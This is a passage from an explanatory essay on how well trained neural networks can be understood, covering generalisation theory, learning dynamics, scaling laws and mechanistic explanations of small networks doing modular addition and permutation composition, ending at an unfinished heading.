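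Demichelis attributes the difficulty to language. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears or its posture. Similarly, the image classifier's label "wolf" in effect meant snow. The abstract *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* describes a related problem in science, where researchers who hoped a model would help them form a theory sometimes need that theory to translate the model's output into scientific concepts.

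Demichelis argues that full transparency is impossible, citing Borges's story of an empire whose map was as large as the empire and therefore useless. His argument is stronger against the possibility of a complete explanation than against the possibility of understanding. An explanation of a network has to leave things out, as any good map does, but that doesn't mean it is wrong about what it includes.

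### Matching the steps as well as the answers

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that a mechanistic explanation must describe the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to parts that exist in the network, trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, and make predictions that could turn out false. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer.

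Suppose somebody claims that one hidden neuron in the counting network detects "only the first input is on" and the other detects "only the second is on". This explanation is behaviourally faithful, since it gives the right output for all four inputs. But it is false, because it implies that the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce different hidden activations, and in the counting network both produce the activations (1, 0).

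How closely the steps must match depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". A rough account may be enough for steering a model, but guaranteeing its safety will require a much more precise one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's approach also depends on the hope that few of a network's important concepts are "alien", meaning that people could not grasp them even with good explanations and plenty of time. They call this hope "Explanatory Optimism" and acknowledge that they offer no argument for it. Even without alien concepts, researchers can end up with rival explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two accounts of the same small network that both looked valid but contradicted each other, so the field needs tests that expose false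 explanations.

### The exclusive-or network and a pocket calculator

A pocket calculator is a useful comparison because hardly anyone calls it a black box. Its user and its designer know very different things about it.

| Standard | Exclusive-or network | Calculator, for its user | Calculator, for its designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | met | not met | not met for the whole chip |
| Decomposability | met | not met | met |
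| Algorithmic transparency | not met | no training | no training |
| Marr's levels | problem and algorithm | problem only | all three |
| Causal | met | not met | met |
| Constructive | met | not met | met |
| Knowing the recipe | met | no training | no training |

Simulatability is too strict as a general test of understanding. No designer could step through a calculator's thousands of transistors in a reasonable time, but designers still understand the calculator by thinking about adders and registers. Lillicrap and Kording's standard does not apply to a calculator at all, and it is too lenient for the exclusive-or network, because somebody who knows the training code meets it even if they have never noticed that h1 is a count.

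A calculator's user can predict almost every answer by doing the arithmetic on paper, without knowing how the machine works. That is good enough until the user divides 1 by 3, multiplies the result by 3 and sees 0.9999999, as happens on many simple calculators. The calculator keeps only eight digits, so it multiplied 0.3333333 by 3. Knowing the rules of arithmetic doesn't explain this error, and a recording of every transistor would contain so much data that the explanation would be hard to find.

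## How much does theory explain about why training works?

Gradient descent lowers the loss on a network's training examples, but people want the network to work on new ones. The generalisation gap is the difference between its error rates on new and training examples. Classical theory explains a small gap by a model's lack of flexibility. A straight line can't pass through a hundred scattered points, so if one fits a hundred measurements closely, the measurements probably follow a real pattern. A 2016 experiment showed that this explanation does not apply to deep networks.

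### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomly labelled the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs, ships and trucks. The photographs no longer contained any information about their labels, so a network could label the training set correctly only by memorising it. The researchers then trained several standard networks on it with the same settings as for the true labels.

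The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly. These are the results for a small version of Inception, an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights.

| Labels | Regularisers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | on | 100% | 89.05% |
| true | off | 100% | 85.75% |
| random | off | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on the test set. The same thing happened on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs and 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network got 95.20% of the random training labels right and 0.11% of the test labels. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it got 59.80% of the test labels right.

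The other traditional explanation for good generalisation was regularisers, which are techniques that discourage overcomplicated solutions. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights. But the table shows that switching regularisers off lowered Inception's accuracy on CIFAR10 by only a few points. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by about 18 points, though the network still did far better than chance.

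Random labels did not make training much slower either. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily as more labels were randomised. A network could therefore memorise the random labels and still learn something from the others.

### Why the classical bounds don't help

A classical bound is an upper limit on the generalisation gap that holds with high probability. The limit depends on the amount of data and on the capacity of the model class, which is the set of all functions the network could compute with some choice of weights. It does not depend on the labels, so it is the same for true and random labels. With random labels the gap is about 90 percentage points, so the limit must be at least that high. For the true labels, the bound therefore guarantees at best that the test error is no more than about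 90%, when the actual error is about 14%.

One standard measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, makes the problem especially plain. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, it is

R = average over random labels σ of [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σi·h(xi) ]

where h is any function in the model class and n is the number of examples. If some choice of weights fits every random labelling, each product σi·h(xi) equals 1, and R takes its largest possible value, 1. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR10 photographs that comes to 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of what Inception has.

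In the random-label experiment, gradient descent reached weights that fitted the labels, so the part of the model class it can reach is rich enough for memorising. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that this rules out one possible defence of the classical account, that gradient descent only ever reaches a small, simple part of the class. They add that the experiment doesn't contradict any theorem, because classical theory gives a guarantee for simple model classes, and a network outside those classes may still generalise well without one.

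The experiment also separates the question of why training fits the training data from the question of why a network does well on new data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, points out that training drives the loss to zero even when there is nothing to learn. A proof that gradient descent will find a low training loss may therefore have no bearing on how well the network does on new data.

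### A preference for simple solutions

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replied that none of this should have been surprising. A model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still favor simple solutions when they fit the data, which Wilson calls a *soft inductive bias*. One of his examples is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150 and a penalty that increases with the power. When the data lie on a straight line, the perfect fit with the smallest penalty is that line, but when the data are noise, the polynomial's high powers let it pass through every point. This old, familiar kind of model behaves much like the networks in the random-label experiment.

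Gradient descent can favor small weights even when nothing in the training objective penalizes large ones. Suppose a linear model has one training example, with inputs 0.1 and 1 and a target of 2. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit it, including (20, 0) and (0, 2). If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them in proportion to their inputs and arrives at about (0.2, 1.98), which has the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit.

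The same example helps explain *double descent*. In classical statistics, test error first falls as a model becomes more flexible, then rises as the model begins to fit noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe how Belkin and others showed in 2019 that the error can then fall again. The error peaks near the size at which the model can only just fit every training example. In the linear example, a model with only the first weight must set it to 20, an extreme value that will give wildly wrong answers on other inputs. Adding a second weight allows a fit with much less extreme values, and gradient descent finds it. The same can happen in models with many weights and many training examples. Wilson notes that physicists described double descent as early as 1989 and that it also occurs in random forests, which contain no neural network.

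Small weights are only part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear-type model exactly to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images halved the error to 0.6%, even though the size of the weights, measured by the square root of the sum of their squares, rose from about 220 to 390.

Wilson's stronger argument is that old theorems already cover these cases. One of them gives each possible network h a weight P(h) before anyone looks at the training data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

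test error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

If P assigns higher probability to networks that a shorter computer file can describe, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the length of the file in bits. The bound depends on the network that training produced, not on every network it might have produced, as a capacity bound does.

Suppose a network fits all 50,000 CIFAR10 training examples and can be compressed to 5,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, the bound on its test error is about 19%. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels cannot normally be compressed below about 166,000 bits, because anyone with the photographs could use it to recover the labels. Its bound is 107%, which correctly guarantees nothing. Wilson cites a real case in which Lotfi and colleagues proved, with at least 95% confidence, that a model with millions of weights made errors on at most 16.6% of CIFAR10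 images.

### Does simplicity explain generalisation?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations of this general kind. Classical theory has theorems that link the simplicity of a model *class* to generalisation, but they know of no theorem that does the same for the simplicity of an individual model. Which models count as simple also depends on the language used to describe them, because the length of a description varies with the language. The number of parameters isn't a reliable measure of simplicity either. The curves sin(αx) have one adjustable number, α, but their capacity is infinite by the classical measure.

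The bound that Wilson uses doesn't fully answer the objection. It holds for any P that is fixed before anyone sees the data. If P gave high weight to a few bizarre networks and training happened to produce one of them, the guarantee would be just as strong. The bound therefore doesn't explain why favoring networks with short files works when the data are photographs.

Wilson offers a partial explanation, suggesting that in large networks the weight settings that generalise well far outnumber those that fit the training data but generalise badly. In one experiment he cites, Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as ones trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent. This suggests that gradient descent is not the main reason training favours weights that generalise well.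 But Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks compress better, and says it is not entirely clear why neural networks learn useful representations so efficiently.

Wilson is right that a network's ability to memorise noise is compatible with old mathematics and that much simpler models can do it too. But researchers can calculate a network's generalisation bound only after they have trained and compressed it. The bound can show that training went well, but it doesn't explain why.

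### Predicting what training will do

Many theorists now try to predict the course of training instead of proving worst-case guarantees. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call this work "learning mechanics", by analogy with branches of physics such as statistical mechanics. They give five kinds of evidence that a theory is emerging: special cases theorists can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple laws found by experiment, theories of the settings engineers choose, and behaviour that recurs across very different networks.

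The best-known solved case is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear step. The smallest example multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, so its output is a·b·x. Suppose the right answer is s·x. Call the product of the weights u = a·b, and let the loss be ½(s − u)². If the steps of gradient descent are very small, the weights change smoothly:

τ·da/dt = b(s − u)
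τ·db/dt = a(s − u)

Here τ sets the time scale. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and the product rule gives

τ·du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Learning is slow when u is close to zero, because the factor u is small, and slow again when u is close to s, because the factor s − u is small. It is fast in between, so a graph of u against time is S-shaped. If u starts at u0, the exact solution is u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u0 − 1)·e^(−2st/τ)).

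A larger linear network learns many such strengths at once. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) gave a full solution for these networks. Under suitable starting weights and input data, the problem splits into separate patterns, each linking a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. Each pattern follows its own equation, where s measures how strongly the pattern appears in the training data. The table shows how a strong pattern (s = 4) and a weak one (s = 1) develop, both starting from u0 = 0.01.

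| Time (in units of τ) | Strong pattern, target 4 | Weak pattern, target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 3.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 3.99 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.97 |

By time 1 the network has learned 88% of the strong pattern and 7% of the weak one. It learns the strong pattern first because it has a second layer. With a single layer, the equation would be τ·du/dt = s − u, and both patterns, starting from zero, would be half learned at about time 0.69.

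The solution predicts the long plateaus and sudden drops in loss that also occur in nonlinear networks. *Neural networks* (2023) describes how the same mathematics reproduces several features of children's conceptual development, including the separation of broad categories before narrow ones. Simon and colleagues report a hypothesis that the solution may also help explain generalisation. If the weak patterns in a data set are mostly noise, a network that learns the strong patterns first will learn the signal before the noise.

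The theory leaves out a lot. As *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) notes, a deep linear network can only represent linear relationships, however complicated its training is. It cannot even compute exclusive-or. Theorists have solved some nonlinear cases, but Simon and colleagues say no unified framework covers them.

### Very wide networks

Another way to make the mathematics tractable is to let the number of neurons in each layer go to infinity. With the usual scaling of the starting weights, something odd then happens. Each weight hardly moves during training, but there are so many that their tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. The network then behaves almost exactly like its linear approximation around the starting weights θ0:

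f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0)·(θ − θ0)

The gradient ∇f stays fixed, so training reduces to a form of linear regression. Theorists can solve this regression, and if they know the structure of the data, they can accurately predict the trained network's error on new examples.

The price is that the hidden layers don't learn anything. Their activations on a given input stay practically where they were at the start, so this limit cannot describe a network that discovers a useful representation, as the exclusive-or network did when it turned its inputs into a count. It also tends to overestimate how much data real networks need. (Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on new material, comes close to this regime.)

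Later work found a different limit, in which the hidden layers do learn. The main change is smaller starting weights in the last layer, which force the other weights to change more. Simon and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a network of 200 hidden neurons trained to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the 200 neurons' weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three neurons' weights. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss still fell but the weights barely changed. The theory predicts when a network will learn features, but not which features a large model will learn from real text.

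### Laws and settings for large models

The best-known regularities in large models came from experiment. Within one family of networks, the loss on new data falls as a power of the number of weights, the amount of data or the amount of computation. For the number of weights N, when neither data nor computation is the bottleneck, the law has the form

L = c·N^(−α)

where c and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Suppose a model with 10 million weights has a loss of 3.0 and one with 100 million has a loss of 2.7. Each tenfold increase then multiplies the loss by 0.9, so the law predicts 2.43 at a billion weights and about 2.19 at ten billion. (These numbers are only an illustration.) Engineers use such laws to decide how to divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more data.

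Nobody can yet explain these laws satisfactorily. Simon and colleagues list several proposed reasons for the power law, but no theory reliably predicts α from the data and the network's design. The law also describes only the average loss over many predictions. A model that wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9 could have almost the same loss as one that ranks them correctly, so the mistake cannot be predicted from the curve.

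Theory has had its clearest practical success with the learning rate, the step size in gradient descent. A poor choice can ruin a training run, and trying many values on a very large model is too expensive. In a standard network setup, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so a value found on a small model is too high for a large one. Greg Yang and colleagues used the mathematics of infinitely wide networks to work out how the starting weights and learning rates should change with width so that the hidden layers keep learning. In their experiments with language models of different widths, the best base rate, meaning the learning rate before this adjustment for width, stayed nearly constant. Engineers can therefore tune the base rate on a small model and use it for a large one.

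Researchers still have to find the best learning rate for the small model by trial and error. The theory also describes what happens as width grows without limit, and it doesn't fully explain why the rate already transfers at the widths people use.

Another regularity concerns the *sharpness* of the loss, its curvature in the direction where it curves most. For a simple loss ½λx², with curvature λ, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns x into (1 − ηλ)x. If η = 0.1 and λ = 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x shrinks towards zero. If λ = 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5 and overshoots by more than the last. Gradient descent diverges when λ is above 2/η, which is 20 here.

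In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when they computed each step from the whole training set, sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered there without training diverging. They called this regime the "edge of stability". Theorists have since explained how overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, and they can closely predict the path of the weights. They cannot explain quantitatively why sharpness first rises in realistic networks. The theory is also less complete for most practical training, which uses small batches of data and more elaborate update rules. It remains unclear why networks in flatter regions sometimes generalise better.

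The evidence for behaviour that recurs across networks is more mixed. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise, and the internal representations of language models become more like those of vision models as the language models improve. If different networks really do learn the same things, a theory of one may apply to others. But how similar two sets of representations look depends heavily on the measure used, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

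### What learning mechanics leaves out

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that engineers found most of their training methods by trial and error, and that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". They expect progress within a decade on ten open problems, including the exponents of the scaling laws and precisely what kind of simplicity, if any, training favours.

Critics doubt that the theory will become very useful. Much of it explains regularities that experiments had already revealed. Its best practical example is the rule for transferring learning rates, but people could largely have found that rule by experiment or worked it out from a simple linear model. Simon and colleagues answer that partial theories are already helping with large models and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. The evidence for the first point comes mainly from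 learning rates, scaling laws and a few new training algorithms. These show that theory can help engineers, but most of what engineers do still lacks a theoretical basis.

Another objection is that theorists study learning methods when they should be studying data. No learning method can do well on every conceivable data set, so the success of deep learning must depend on structure in real data, and most solvable models replace real data with something much simpler. The random-label experiment supports this objection, since Zhang and colleagues changed only the labels and generalisation disappeared. But a theory of data might not be enough, because two learning methods can draw different conclusions from the same examples. Simon and colleagues think that theories of both data and learning methods are necessary.

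For the dispute over black boxes, the most important objection to learning mechanics is its limited scope. It describes coarse, aggregate quantities such as average loss and sharpness, so it mainly addresses the coarser side of what Stein and Raidl call learning opacity. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and concede that learning mechanics alone is too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They hope it will eventually explain how the mechanisms that interpretability researchers find develop during training. Theorists have begun to do this for small networks that learn modular arithmetic.

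Even a perfect theory of the loss would not explain what a language model knows or what methods it uses, just as you can't tell the two exclusive-or networks apart by their training loss, which is zero for both.

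## Has any trained network been explained completely?

The best-known candidate is a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. Hours on a clock face add in the same way modulo 12, so three hours after 10 is 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues claimed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) to have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm this network learned.

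The network has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. It receives a, b and an equals sign, and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. There are only 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest.

### Addition by rotation

The algorithm starts by placing the numbers on a circle. The number a becomes the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, and it fixes how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which two identities from school trigonometry make possible:

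cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

A third identity gives the score of each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder, because a full turn around the circle leads back to the same point.

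Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1. Each step around the circle is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 becomes (−0.223, −0.975) and 4 becomes (−0.901, −0.434). The first identity gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. The point (−0.223, 0.975) is where the number 2 sits on the circle, and 2 is indeed the remainder when 9 is divided by 7. The scores are:

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
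|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The right answer scores 0.38 higher than the runner-up. With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart, so the runner-up scores 0.9985 and the margin shrinks to 0.0015. A tiny error could then change the answer. Using a different frequency doesn't help, because some other number is always next to the right one. At k = 14, for example, that neighbour is the number 8 places away, since 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113. The network could widen the margin by multiplying every score by a huge factor, but that would take large weights, which weight decay penalises.

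The network adds up the scores from five frequencies. A wrong answer that scores almost as high as the right one at one frequency usually scores badly at another. This table gives the scores for the right answer and three wrong ones, with all frequencies weighted equally.

| Distance from right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
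| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than the one 16 places away, so the margin is 2.41, more than a thousand times the margin with a single frequency.

The identities require the network to multiply a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. An attention head can do this because it multiplies each vector it copies by an attention weight, which depends on both inputs. In Nanda and colleagues' network, two of the four heads form products this way, each at one frequency. The other two heads mainly amplify the sines and cosines, so the MLP layer has to compute the remaining products.

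### The evidence from ablations

Nanda and colleagues tested the algorithm by removing parts of the network's computation. When they deleted any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss rose sharply. When they deleted everything except those five, the loss fell by 70%, from about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸.

They also identified ten directions in the MLP activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these ten halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the loss of about 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

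Ablations rarely improve a network. This improvement suggests that the deleted material was mostly noise, but it also means that the network differs slightly from the algorithm. A sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency, and the other 79 fit it less well.

The explanation had a larger gap in the middle. Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP activations contain the sines and cosines the algorithm needs but, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, they did not explain how ReLU neurons produce them.

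### Why the network suddenly generalised

The algorithm also helped to explain grokking, the delayed jump from memorising to generalising, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022 in small networks trained on such tasks. Nanda and colleagues' network soon got all its training questions right, but its test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

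Once the researchers knew the finished network's five key frequencies, they measured two quantities in copies saved earlier in training. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only those frequencies contribute to the scores, and it falls as the circular algorithm takes shape. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training questions when those frequencies are removed, and it is low only if the network can answer in some other way, such as from memory.

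| Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

In the first phase, the network memorises the training questions. In the second, it gradually builds the circular algorithm and relies on it more and more, but the test loss doesn't change because the memorised answers still add noise to the scores for new questions. In the third, the network loses the memorised answers and the test loss falls sharply, so the sudden improvement is the end of a gradual process.

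Weight decay seems to drive the process. Once the network has memorised its training set, its loss is close to zero, so the main remaining pressure is to shrink the weights. The circular algorithm fits the same data with smaller weights. The networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation, and the delay disappeared when the researchers supplied enough training data.

Varma and colleagues developed this into a theory in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient generalising one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the theory predicted two effects that experiments then confirmed. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to failing on new examples. In semi-grokking, the delayed improvement stops partway. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that researchers soon found grokking in networks other than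 transformers, though some had suspected that it occurred only in transformers.

This is one of the best available explanations of a change during training, but it works only in hindsight. The two measures depend on the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues learned from the finished network. They acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the change would come. The theory also does not explain why training settled on these five frequencies. Four other runs that differed only in random seed settled on different sets of three or four frequencies.

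### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 59 and found that other networks add differently. They named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock. They compared a standard one-layer transformer, which used the Clock, with a version whose attention was held constant so that its heads could not multiply.

The second network also placed the numbers on circles, but then it simply averaged the two points. In the example modulo 7, the numbers 5 and 4 lie five and four steps around the circle, so their average points in the direction of four and a half steps. Doubling that angle gives nine steps, which is the position of 2. The numbers 0 and 2 also add up to 2. Their average points in the direction of one step, exactly opposite, and doubling that angle gives 2 again. All pairs with the same sum thus have averages on a single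 line through the centre, and the network only has to work out which line it is. The regions around these lines look like slices, so Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm the Pizza. Its scores have the form

|cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor, the distance of the average from the centre, is the algorithm's weak point. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the distance is only 0.22, so the margin drops from 0.38 to 0.08. On a twelve-hour clock face, 1 and 7 average to the exact centre, and so do 2 and 8, so a network using only that circle could not distinguish their sums. The network avoids this problem by using several circles, because two numbers that are opposite each other on one circle may not be opposite on another.

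When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for 75%. A researcher who had thought only of the Clock might have taken 75% as fair support for it. When each network was cut down to three circles, the Clock network still got every answer right, but the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%.

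The researchers then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs and found a sharp change from Pizza to Clock. In wider networks, the change came at a higher strength. Both kinds of network answered every question correctly, just as the two exclusive-or networks did.

Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged their numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. The test for a circle was strict, so some of the rest may have had nearly circular arrangements, but others arranged their numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left those for later study. Nanda and colleagues had explained their own network and closely similar ones, but not how networks in general add modulo p.

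### Two explanations of how networks combine shuffles

Two groups of researchers disagreed more seriously over a related task, explaining the same kind of network in incompatible ways. The network had to combine permutations, or shuffles, of a set of objects. Given two shuffles, it had to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and mathematicians call these shuffles, together with this way of combining them, the group S5. The numbers modulo 113, combined by addition, are also a group.

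In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed an algorithm for combining two elements, a and b, of any finite group. It uses a representation, which assigns each element a matrix so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their elements. The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by multiplying the result by the matrix for the inverse of c and adding up the diagonal. The score is highest when c is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

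The evidence resembled that for modular addition. Two representations accounted for 85% of the variation in one network's scores, and using only those two reduced the loss by 70%. Which representations a network learned, and in what order, varied from run to run.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They concluded that the neurons kept track of *cosets*, sets of shuffles that share a property, such as moving the first card to fifth place.

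The input to one of their neurons is zero when the first card ends up in fifth place and nonzero otherwise. This input is the sum of two numbers. The first depends on where the first shuffle puts the card: 4 for first place, then 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the other places in order. The second depends on which place the second shuffle moves to fifth, and it uses the same values with the signs reversed. Suppose the first shuffle puts the card in second place, which contributes 2. If the second shuffle moves second place to fifth, it contributes −2 and the sum is zero. If it moves fourth place to fifth, it contributes 2 and the sum is 4. Checking all 25 combinations of card and place identifies the combined shuffle.

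A ReLU neuron also outputs zero for negative sums, so it misses some of the cases where the card ends up elsewhere. The networks make up for this with extra neurons that have the signs reversed. If that is right, replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which is zero only when the sum is zero, should improve the network. Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 networks. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the average loss fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻¹². There would be no reason to expect this improvement if the networks used the matrix algorithm.

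Most of the earlier evidence was compatible with both explanations. The earlier team had measured the pattern in the scores correctly, but Stander and colleagues proved that counting shared cosets can produce the same pattern as the earlier team's algorithm, which multiplies matrices.

### Attempts to reconcile the accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed. The representations are present in the weights, but all they do is shuffle a small set of vectors that the network has learned. For S5, a typical set is five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. On this account, Chughtai and colleagues, who noticed the representations, and Stander and colleagues, who noticed the cosets, had each described part of the same mechanism.

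*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) makes a similar attempt for the Clock and the Pizza, arguing that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, several whole numbers below 15 leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, but only 8 also leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5.

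A prime such as 59 or 113 cannot be split exactly in this way, but a frequency splits it approximately. In one of Zhong and colleagues' Pizza networks, neurons with frequency 15 that respond strongly to a number also respond strongly to the numbers four places away, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Likewise, in the table for p = 113, frequency 14 hardly distinguishes the right answer from one eight places away. Each frequency rules out some answers, and together they leave only one.

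The Clock and the Pizza can share an abstract plan and still differ in their steps. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that the Clock has to multiply the two embeddings (the vectors that stand for the inputs), while the Pizza only adds them. This difference matters in practice because only the Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

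All these disputes concerned explanations that had passed ablation tests. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test. If researchers understand a network, they should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. The shorter the proof and the higher the accuracy it guarantees, the better the explanation.

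Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layer, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies what it attends to. In the list 50, 49, 49, 49, for example, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention, more than the three 49s combined.

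Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that relied on this explanation to different degrees. The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible lists, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain simple lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the lists that mix them. The shortest proofs use the whole explanation, including the claim that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number.

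| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple lists | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Some other short proofs about the same networks guaranteed only about 30%. The guarantee drops because a proof must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, whereas an ablation tests only one particular replacement. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was generally higher for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely, which suggests that the guarantee measures faithfulness.

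Small errors were the main obstacle. The attention calculation multiplies four matrices, each of which is close to a much simpler one. But when Gross and colleagues simplified all four and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

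Wu and colleagues applied this test to the explanations of the shuffling networks. Their own explanation gave a proof that ran three times as fast as trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the S5 networks they trained. They could not derive any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone by a proof shorter than brute force. This is strong evidence that the newer explanation is more complete. For the other 55% of networks, it is unclear whether the explanation is wrong or merely too loose to support a proof.

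### How neurons do trigonometry

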